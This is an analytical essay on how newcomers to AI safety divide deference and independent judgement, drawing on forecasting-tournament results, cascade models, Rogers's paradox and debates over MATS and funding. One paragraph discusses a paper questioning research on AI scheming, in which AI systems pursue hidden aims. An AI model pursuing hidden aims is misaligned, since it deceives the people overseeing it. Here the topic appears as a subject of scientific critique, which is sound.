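TsviBT still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, and takes the episode as evidence that deference does damage even when people defer to the best person. Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to a problem, but that picking a direction is a different skill, and people were wrong to defer to him on that. A third participant took Wei Dai to mean that the problem was following the wrong person, though Wei Dai had also questioned whether people needed to defer at all.

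These diagnoses suggest different remedies. If people deferred to the wrong person, they should choose a better one. But if they had all followed Wei Dai, they would have avoided Yudkowsky's mistakes and shared Wei Dai's instead. Choosing a better leader makes the shared errors smaller on average, but just as many people make them.

It is also uncertain whether the strategy was a mistake. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". A campaign in 2010 to stop people building advanced AI might therefore have found few listeners. TsviBT credits Yudkowsky more than anyone else for whatever chance such a campaign now has, because he brought together much of the community that might run it. Another commenter feared that the community's main effect was to draw talented young people into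 building AI. Nobody can rerun the period with a different strategy, so the case is better as an illustration of how a shared strategic error could arise than as proof that one did.

### Training programmes and a close-knit field

Many newcomers enter the field through programmes such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

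In an online exchange about the programme, its organisers said they worried that it might fill the field with naive views and that scholars might defer to their mentors without examining important assumptions. A commenter pointed out that discouraging deference could make the first problem worse, because beginners often have naive views as a result of learning from other beginners instead of from experienced people. The commenter thought that learning from and deferring to mentors should be the starting point, and wanted more mentors who were willing to teach.

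According to the reply on behalf of MATS, if nobody absorbs what experts know, the field fills with overconfident beginners who repeat the same basic mistakes. MATS therefore selects people who are good at absorbing a mentor's way of thinking, and generally hasn't accepted scholars without a mentor. But if everyone then keeps their mentor's view, the field gets stuck in its existing approaches, so MATS also has scholars examine their assumptions and debate with one another.

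Neither side offered a measurement of how much scholars defer. March's warning about choosing recruits who already agree may apply to the selection step. But scholars can absorb a mentor's view quickly without agreeing with it, and understanding a mentor well makes them better placed to find the mentor's mistakes. MATS could check how much scholars defer by asking them the same disputed questions on arrival and departure, and comparing their answers with the mentors'.

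The funding and social ties around newcomers may matter more than any one training programme. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given more than $205 million to groups working on powerful AI. It and a few like-minded donors fund much of the training, and many funders, researchers and AI company staff live in the Bay Area or London and share friends, houses and partners. Transformer, which makes this criticism, itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

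The article's best example of crowding is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what AI models do by studying their inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to this work ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods, which is a concrete harm of insularity. But two of those academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, attribute part of the surge to students needing advisers and funders needing people to fund. If they are right, researchers may crowd into a topic without believing it is the best one, and persuading them to judge for themselves wouldn't spread them across more topics.

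Another paper discussed in the article compares research on scheming, in which AI systems pursue hidden aims, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. It observes that a small, overlapping group of authors, who already expected powerful AI soon, wrote most of the papers reporting scheming. Every small field has overlapping authors, so the overlap alone shows little. The objection would be much stronger if outsiders repeated the experiments and failed to get the same results.

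Insularity also saves time. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for his research team, said it was far easier to take on someone he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. For people who expect human-level AI within two years, that is a serious delay. But if they took that expectation from others, it has also led them to avoid some of the outside scrutiny that might have corrected it.

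### Forecasts that have since resolved

Some forecasts can now be scored against the facts, although strategies cannot. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

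| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were closer every time, assigning two to four times as much probability to the actual result. All four results depended on how fast AI models improved in general, so multiplying the four ratios, which favours the experts by about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. If the results amount to one test, the advantage is about 3 to 1.

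Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts overestimated it by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts' greater accuracy on AI may therefore partly reflect a common tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but not on hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

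The tournament does little to help a newcomer decide whom to believe about extinction, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since run a regular panel of AI experts. In August and September 2025, it asked 277 of them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public answered similarly.

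In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

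The low forecasts partly reflected how long official acceptance takes. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which happens at least two years after publication and took more than seven for the one prize awarded before 2026. If it took that long again, the correct answer for 2030 would be no, even though the mathematics was finished in 2026. The reasons people gave are a fairer test than their numbers. Many who gave low figures wrote that the problems required deep conceptual breakthroughs beyond current kinds of AI, and they turned out to be wrong.

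Much of the disagreement concerned which authority to trust. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. That June, the president of the Clay institute said AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that his forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. He settled on 40% by 2030, about twice the median of either group. Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, and his predicted date was a couple of months too early. But people who deferred to him did better than people who deferred to the mathematicians' own institute, so seniority in mathematics would have been a poor guide for a newcomer choosing whom to trust.

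By spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares people's answers nine months apart on a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040. Experts' ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Both groups still seem to have expected too little progress in the short run. They forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the hours a human expert would need. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

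### How people close to the field did

Few of the forecasters discussed so far were newcomers to AI risk. The 421 people who forecast 2025 AI progress in an AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 were closer to being newcomers. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI above 10%. The table shows their median forecasts, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

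| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
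| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

If these people had been copying exaggerated claims from one another, most of their forecasts should have been too high. Only two were, and one of those concerned public opinion. TsviBT thinks the field's apparent consensus that human-level AI is less than a decade away is somewhat overconfident. These results don't support that view, but they don't refute it either, because progress on tests can be faster than progress towards human-level AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

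Cotra came third of the 421, so the people who named her in 2022 had picked someone with real skill at short-range forecasting. Her ranking doesn't settle whether they were right to adopt her long-range date, and she has since deferred to others for much of that judgement.

### Copying, shared evidence and selection

One forum writer found views on human-level AI "suspiciously correlated", as if people had picked them up from friends and popular writing. A reader replied that this seemed hard to disprove. People can also make the same mistake because they relied on the same evidence.

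The revenue forecast in AI Digest's survey is a clear example of a shared error. The survey gave every respondent a combined revenue rate of $4.7 billion for the three companies, but that figure relied on months-old data, and the true rate was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the first number and $19.2 billion from the second. Hundreds of people could have made this mistake without consulting one another. However, most of the miss came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew almost fivefold.

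Superforecasters had less reason than people in AI safety to follow Cotra or Yudkowsky, yet they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. Deference to the leaders of AI risk is therefore unlikely to explain why so many forecasts were too low. The experts on the institute's panel also didn't simply adopt what AI companies told them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, and that about half of the total variation comes from experts disagreeing with one another.

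Shared evidence can't fully explain why people within a community agree, because communities with access to the same public evidence reach very different conclusions. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected AI that beats human workers at every task by 2030. The experts on the institute's panel gave a median of 2050 for a lower standard that left out physical work, assuming that AI reaches it this century. Copying within each community could produce this gap, but so could selection. People who find early dates convincing are more likely to read a newsletter about AI forecasts or move into AI safety, so members of a community can share a view without having copied it from each other.

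Mistakes that the evidence could not have suggested, such as the confusion over Kokotajlo's median, are a better sign of copying. The timing of changes in forecasts would also help identify it. If a prominent forecaster moved her date by five years in a month without important news, and hundreds of other people soon moved theirs the same way, that would show they were following her, whatever they had reported about whom they defer to.

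## How a field could divide deference and independent judgement among its members

Ten experts estimate when AI will be able to do a certain task. Each has an error variance of 1, and because they read the same papers and talk to one another, the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Their average has an error variance of 0.55. Ten more experts of the same kind would lower it only to 0.525, and no number of experts could lower it below 0.5.

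Ten newcomers could help much more. Suppose each has an error variance of 9, as in the earlier examples, but their errors are independent of the experts' and of one another's. Their average has a variance of 0.9. If the field gives that average 38% of the weight and the experts' average 62%, the combined variance is 0.341, compared with 0.3625 for a plain average of all twenty people. Even one such newcomer, with a weight of about 6%, would lower the variance to 0.518, a bigger improvement than ten extra experts would bring.

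The gain shrinks quickly when errors overlap.

| Who joins the ten experts | Variance with the best weights | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ten more experts | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Ten newcomers with independent errors | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Ten newcomers who share a bias of their own | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| Ten newcomers who share the experts' common error | 0.547 | 0.73 |
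| Ten newcomers who all copy one of the experts | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Newcomers who share a bias of their own have errors with a correlation of 1/3, as they might if they had all absorbed the same idea from films. Newcomers who learned the subject from the experts' writings share the experts' common error and add independent mistakes. Their estimates add almost nothing to collective accuracy even with the best weights, and they make a plain average less accurate.

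A funder therefore needs to know which newcomers she is dealing with, but she usually doesn't know. In *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) note that a simple average works less well when advisers differ in skill or their advice is correlated. Their program learns better ways to combine the advice, and can even use an adviser who does worse than chance by learning to do the opposite. But it learns by acting on the advice and observing the result, which a funder could do with forecasts of next year's test scores but not with estimates of P(doom). Weighting people by their confidence instead can go badly wrong if that confidence is inaccurate.

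She can still be cautious by giving the newcomers' average a small weight, which gets her much of the possible gain with almost no risk. At a weight of 13%, the variance is 0.43 when the newcomers' errors are independent, 0.48 when they share a bias of their own, 0.55 when they share the experts' error and 0.56 when they copy one expert.

### Different roles for different people

In a June 2022 comment on Joey's post, Emrik suggested that people should decide how much to defer based on the role they want to play in their community, and described three such roles.

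Decision-makers allocate money, jobs or influence. Their results depend on the accuracy of their beliefs, so they should defer whenever somebody seems to have better information. Their opinions are then based heavily on other people's, which makes it unsafe for anyone else to defer to them.

Explorers look for insights into problems that nobody has solved. They should favour neglected approaches and try to search where other explorers aren't, even if this makes their own beliefs less accurate. Emrik thinks an explorer can be wrong about things other people already have right, as long as she is right about something they have wrong.

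Forecasters produce estimates for others to rely on. Each should follow the rule that would work best if other forecasters who reason the same way followed it too. Sometimes that means reporting an independent impression, and sometimes reporting how strongly their evidence favours a claim. Emrik warns forecasters not to ignore good evidence just because it is hard to explain.

Explorers provide the clearest case for specialising. If twenty of them each try a different idea with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%, compared with 5% if they all try the same idea. Each explorer is probably wrong either way, and a decision-maker who was wrong that often would do serious harm.

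But nobody assigns these roles. Emrik expects people to choose by their strengths and by what they think the community lacks, and a newcomer is a poor judge of both. She has no track record showing whether her forecasts are reliable, and she would probably have to ask the experts what the community lacks. Exploring may also appeal most to people who overrate their originality, since an explorer can always excuse a wrong belief as part of the job.

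Emrik adds that nobody plays only one role, which makes the proposal more useful to newcomers. Someone in her first year controls little money, but she makes one large decision about resources, which is how to spend her own time. Emrik thinks she should defer freely on that decision, even if the job she then takes is to explore. Stefan made a similar point in the same discussion. Effective altruists often encourage people to start new projects, so a person who defers to that advice will start one. An organisation can also hire a newcomer for six months to look into neglected ideas, then judge from her work whether exploring suits her. Her work is better evidence than her own guess, but this approach depends on an employer who can recognise when a strange idea is good.

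In another discussion, Emrik argued that deferring to people who know better is fairly harmless as long as nobody defers to you in turn. Emrik was optimistic about effective altruism partly because people there mostly defer to those with more standing, so opinions seldom travel in a circle and come back looking like new evidence. One-way deference prevents that kind of double-counting, but not the kind in the last row of the table, where no expert listens to the ten newcomers, yet anyone who averages all twenty answers counts one expert eleven times.

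### How many people should judge before they see the others' choices

One remedy for information cascades is to let several people choose before anyone sees the choices. These people can't learn from one another, so the group can be too large as well as too small, and the economist Daniel Sgroi worked out the best size.

Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, uses the earlier cascade model, except that someone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin instead of following her own signal. A planner picks the people who decide at the start, whom Sgroi calls guinea pigs. The table shows how many guinea pigs, including the person who would have gone first anyway, the planner should use to make the whole group's choices as good as possible.

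| Chance that one person's signal is right | Guinea pigs in a group of 50 | Guinea pigs in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 20 | 38 |
| 67% | 14 | 22 |
| 75% | 12 | 14 |
| 80% | 10 | 12 |
| 99% | 4 | 6 |

Suppose 100 newcomers choose between two research directions, and each has a two in three chance of being right when judging alone. If they all judge alone, about 67 choose correctly. If they choose in sequence, each seeing the earlier choices, about 71 do. If 22 of them act as "guinea pigs", who judge alone before the others see their choices, the total rises to about 89, because the other 78 are each right about 95% of the time. The exact number of guinea pigs matters less than having some. With ten, about 86 people choose correctly, and with 50, about 83 do.

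Late arrivals in the ordinary sequence are right only 71% of the time here, compared with 80% in the earlier example of a cascade. The whole difference comes from people breaking ties with a coin toss, which hides what they know. Following her own signal in a tie doesn't lower a newcomer's chance of being right, because both options look equally good, and this alone helps the people after her. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the subject, describes the same effect in people who slightly overrate their own information. They break ties in its favour, and everyone later in the sequence does better on average.

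The review also shows why experts should speak last. Suppose the first person to choose is known to be very slightly better informed than everyone else. The second person will copy her whatever his own signal is, and so will everyone after him, so the group uses only one signal and is right about 67% of the time. If she had gone second, a cascade would not have started immediately. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. Some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, still do. A research group could do the same by having its newest members write down their opinions of a plan before the leader speaks.

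Sgroi assumes that the signals are independent. If all 22 guinea pigs have read the same misleading introduction to AI risk, they will confidently mislead the other 78. His planner also has to stop the guinea pigs from looking at other people's choices. Everyone should welcome the scheme before the guinea pigs are chosen, since it raises each person's chance of being right from 71% to 89%, but once chosen, each guinea pig would rather look.

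### Who pays for independence

In the cascade model, the third person to choose is usually the first with a reason to ignore her own signal. Rich and Liu (2024) simulated the earlier version of the model, without coin tosses, for ten people in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*. The third person was right 74% of the time when she used all the evidence she had, including the earlier choices, and 67% of the time when she always followed her own signal. But when she followed her own signal, the fifth to tenth people were each two or three percentage points more accurate.

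With fewer than eight people in the sequence, her loss is larger than everyone else's combined gain. In a field of 100, her loss of 7 points produces almost three more correct choices. But later people have to know what she is doing, because they will misread her choice if they think she weighed all the evidence.

Should people in her position therefore go against the crowd? In *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (2005), Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen looked for the best behaviour in a more general version of the model, where some people's evidence is stronger than others'. In their version, an endless line of people with the same preferences choose from a short list of actions. Each cares about later people's results as well as her own, though less about people further in the future. Nobody, including a planner, can see another person's evidence.

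Under a technical condition on how the strength of evidence varies, people in this model should lean against the popular choice, and lean harder the more popular it becomes. Suppose earlier choices favour A by 4 to 1. Someone who cares only about being right should choose B if her own evidence favours B by more than 4 to 1, but someone who also cares about her successors should choose B on somewhat weaker evidence, perhaps 3 to 1. The lower threshold makes her choice more informative, because with the higher one almost everyone picks A whatever they know, and later people learn very little from another A.

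This policy is much milder than contrarianism for its own sake. In this example, a person whose evidence favours B by only 1.5 to 1 would still choose A. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) also concludes that herds should still form, though less readily the more people care about those who come later. Some of those herds will be wrong. Smith and Sørensen attribute this to how little a choice from a short list can convey, since even perfectly unselfish people could not show their successors how strong their evidence was.

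Smith and colleagues also find that the best incentive scheme rewards people whose successor makes the same choice. Scientists already get something like this when others take up their approach. The scheme works in the model because successors copy only for good reasons, but in a field where people copy whoever is famous, it would reward people for being famous.

Rich and Liu compare the third person's choice to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if neither is. If everybody cooperates, somebody who takes part in many such sequences will lose accuracy when she is third and gain it when she is fifth or later. In sequences of ten people with places assigned at random, she can expect to gain six times for every time she loses, so everybody benefits overall. The comparison fails if the same people are always asked to give up accuracy,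 as they would be in a field that expected independence only from newcomers and let senior researchers copy one another. Newcomers might still accept the arrangement if they expected to benefit from the next cohort's independence, but many leave the field before then.

People often follow their own evidence when copying would be more accurate. In the first laboratory test of cascades, by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, when a person's own evidence conflicted with all the evidence together, 26% of guesses matched the person's own evidence. In another experiment, professional traders declined to join a cascade 51% of the time and students 39%. The traders avoided more wrong cascades and earned about as much as the students. Economists have tended to call people who decline to copy irrational. Rich and Liu suspect that many are cooperating, and suggest that this might be explained by repeated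 dealings with the same people, or by something else that explains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They have not tested this, and overconfidence would produce the same choices.

### Why copying can leave a group no better off

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a related problem, now called Rogers's paradox. In his model of how social learning evolves, a population that can copy does no better than one that can't, even though copying saves effort.

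Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and finding it for oneself takes away 0.3, so people who investigate end up with 0.7. Copying takes away nothing. Each copier takes last year's answer from a random member of the group, but the right answer has a 10% chance of changing each year.

| Share of people who copy | Value to a copier | Value to an investigator | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
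| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first copiers do very well, because nearly everyone they copy has investigated. As more people copy, they increasingly copy one another, and old answers circulate for longer. The group does best when about half its members copy, but at that point a copier is still better off than an investigator, so people keep switching to copying. They stop when 74% of the group copies, because copying is then worth no more than investigating, and the group average is the same as if copying were impossible.

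A transfer from copiers to investigators would remove the advantage of copying. If half the group copied and each copier gave 0.06 to an investigator, both would have about 0.76 and nobody would gain by switching. A field can make this transfer through grants, jobs or credit for people who check claims. These reward checking whatever the result, so the field doesn't need to know in advance who is right.

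In 2007, Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed another remedy, in which each person copies first and investigates only if the copied answer fails. If everyone does this and can always recognise a wrong answer, the average rises to 0.97, before counting the effort of checking. If they notice only half of the wrong answers, it is still 0.88, but if they notice fewer than about a fifth, they do worse than people who never copy. Copying first is therefore much riskier for views about whether superintelligence would be controllable than for methods of testing AI models, because a newcomer will often find out within weeks that a borrowed method doesn't work but may never find out that a borrowed view is wrong.

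### Four ways to divide the work

A field could ask some people to judge for themselves and others to defer, or it could ask everyone to do both, on different questions, at different times or for different purposes.

| Division | Cost to the newcomer | Gain to the field | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| By person: a few newcomers judge everything for themselves and the rest defer | Nothing for most; for the few, less accurate beliefs and perhaps a slower career | Independent answers on every question, and people who can see how the answers fit together | The most confident people volunteer, and their biases affect every question |
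| By question: each newcomer investigates one question and defers on the others | Some weeks or months of work, with expert views on everything else | Every question gets some independent checks | Popular questions attract too many people, and nobody checks assumptions that several questions share |
| By stage: each newcomer judges first, then reads the experts | The time it takes to form a first answer | Estimates free of the experts' influence | She has already heard the experts' answer, or nobody records hers |
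| By purpose: each newcomer reports her own estimate but acts on the shared view | The effort of keeping two views, and little feedback on her own | Her information reaches others without costing her decisions any accuracy | Her own estimate drifts towards the shared one, and everyone does the same work |

A field can divide the work of independent judgement by person or by question, and the total amount of work can be the same. Suppose there are 100 newcomers and ten questions that each take one person a month. Ten newcomers could spend ten months each on all the questions, or all 100 could spend a month on one question each. Either way, every question gets ten independent answers, enough to lower the variance from 0.55 to 0.34 in the example with ten experts. Dividing by question spreads the work more fairly, and a newcomer who always expects AI to progress too fast distorts only one answer.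 But none of the 100 is likely to notice that the answer to one question contradicts the answer to another.

Joey suggests that the questions people investigate for themselves should change with experience. Someone who has read one book on effective altruism should defer about which charities are best, but look into whether the organisation that ranks them deserves trust. After a year or two, she should investigate which cause to work on. Only people with years of full-time experience should look for the biggest weaknesses in the movement's views. For Joey, investigating means reading the original arguments and their best critics and checking a few assumptions, rather than asking the leader of one's local group, which would be another kind of deference.

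This is sensible advice for a person making her own decisions, and choosing whom to trust does come first. It is less suitable for deciding where a newcomer's answer would help other people, because her answer is more likely to help on a narrow question that few have examined. Joey partly allows for this, since he also wants people to investigate questions that relatively few others are considering.

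Dividing by stage, where possible, sacrifices the least individual accuracy. The newcomer can adopt the experts' view as soon as she has written down her own, so her final belief need not be any less accurate than if she had deferred from the start. As with the blind forecasts at Estimize, somebody has to collect the first answers before people revise them. A training programme could do this by giving each cohort an unpublished experiment and asking them to predict the results.

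A forum user's early results from simulating deference favour combining this with a division by purpose. People in the simulations usually became more accurate when they deferred to the crowd, but the community found it harder to reach the truth if others mistook their deferential guesses for independent ones. When everyone deferred heavily, and people were about as unsure what the community thought as they were about the question itself, deferring seemed to reduce even the individual's own accuracy. The user concluded that people should share independent judgements, combine them, and defer to the combined answer when they act. The model contained no experts and the user gave no figures, so these results support the arithmetic only weakly.

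Dividing deference and independent judgement by stage or by purpose does not get anyone to try a neglected approach, because everyone still acts on the same view. Large projects depend on people who follow a leader's decisions without necessarily believing they are right, but someone still has to start the other projects. A field therefore needs some division by person, and a funder can cover most of the cost by paying a few people to explore. The funder could also ask them to examine the assumptions that many questions share, which newcomers who each work on one question would miss. These are also the assumptions that newcomers are most likely to have copied from the experts, so the funder might do better to look for people who learned to think about risk elsewhere.
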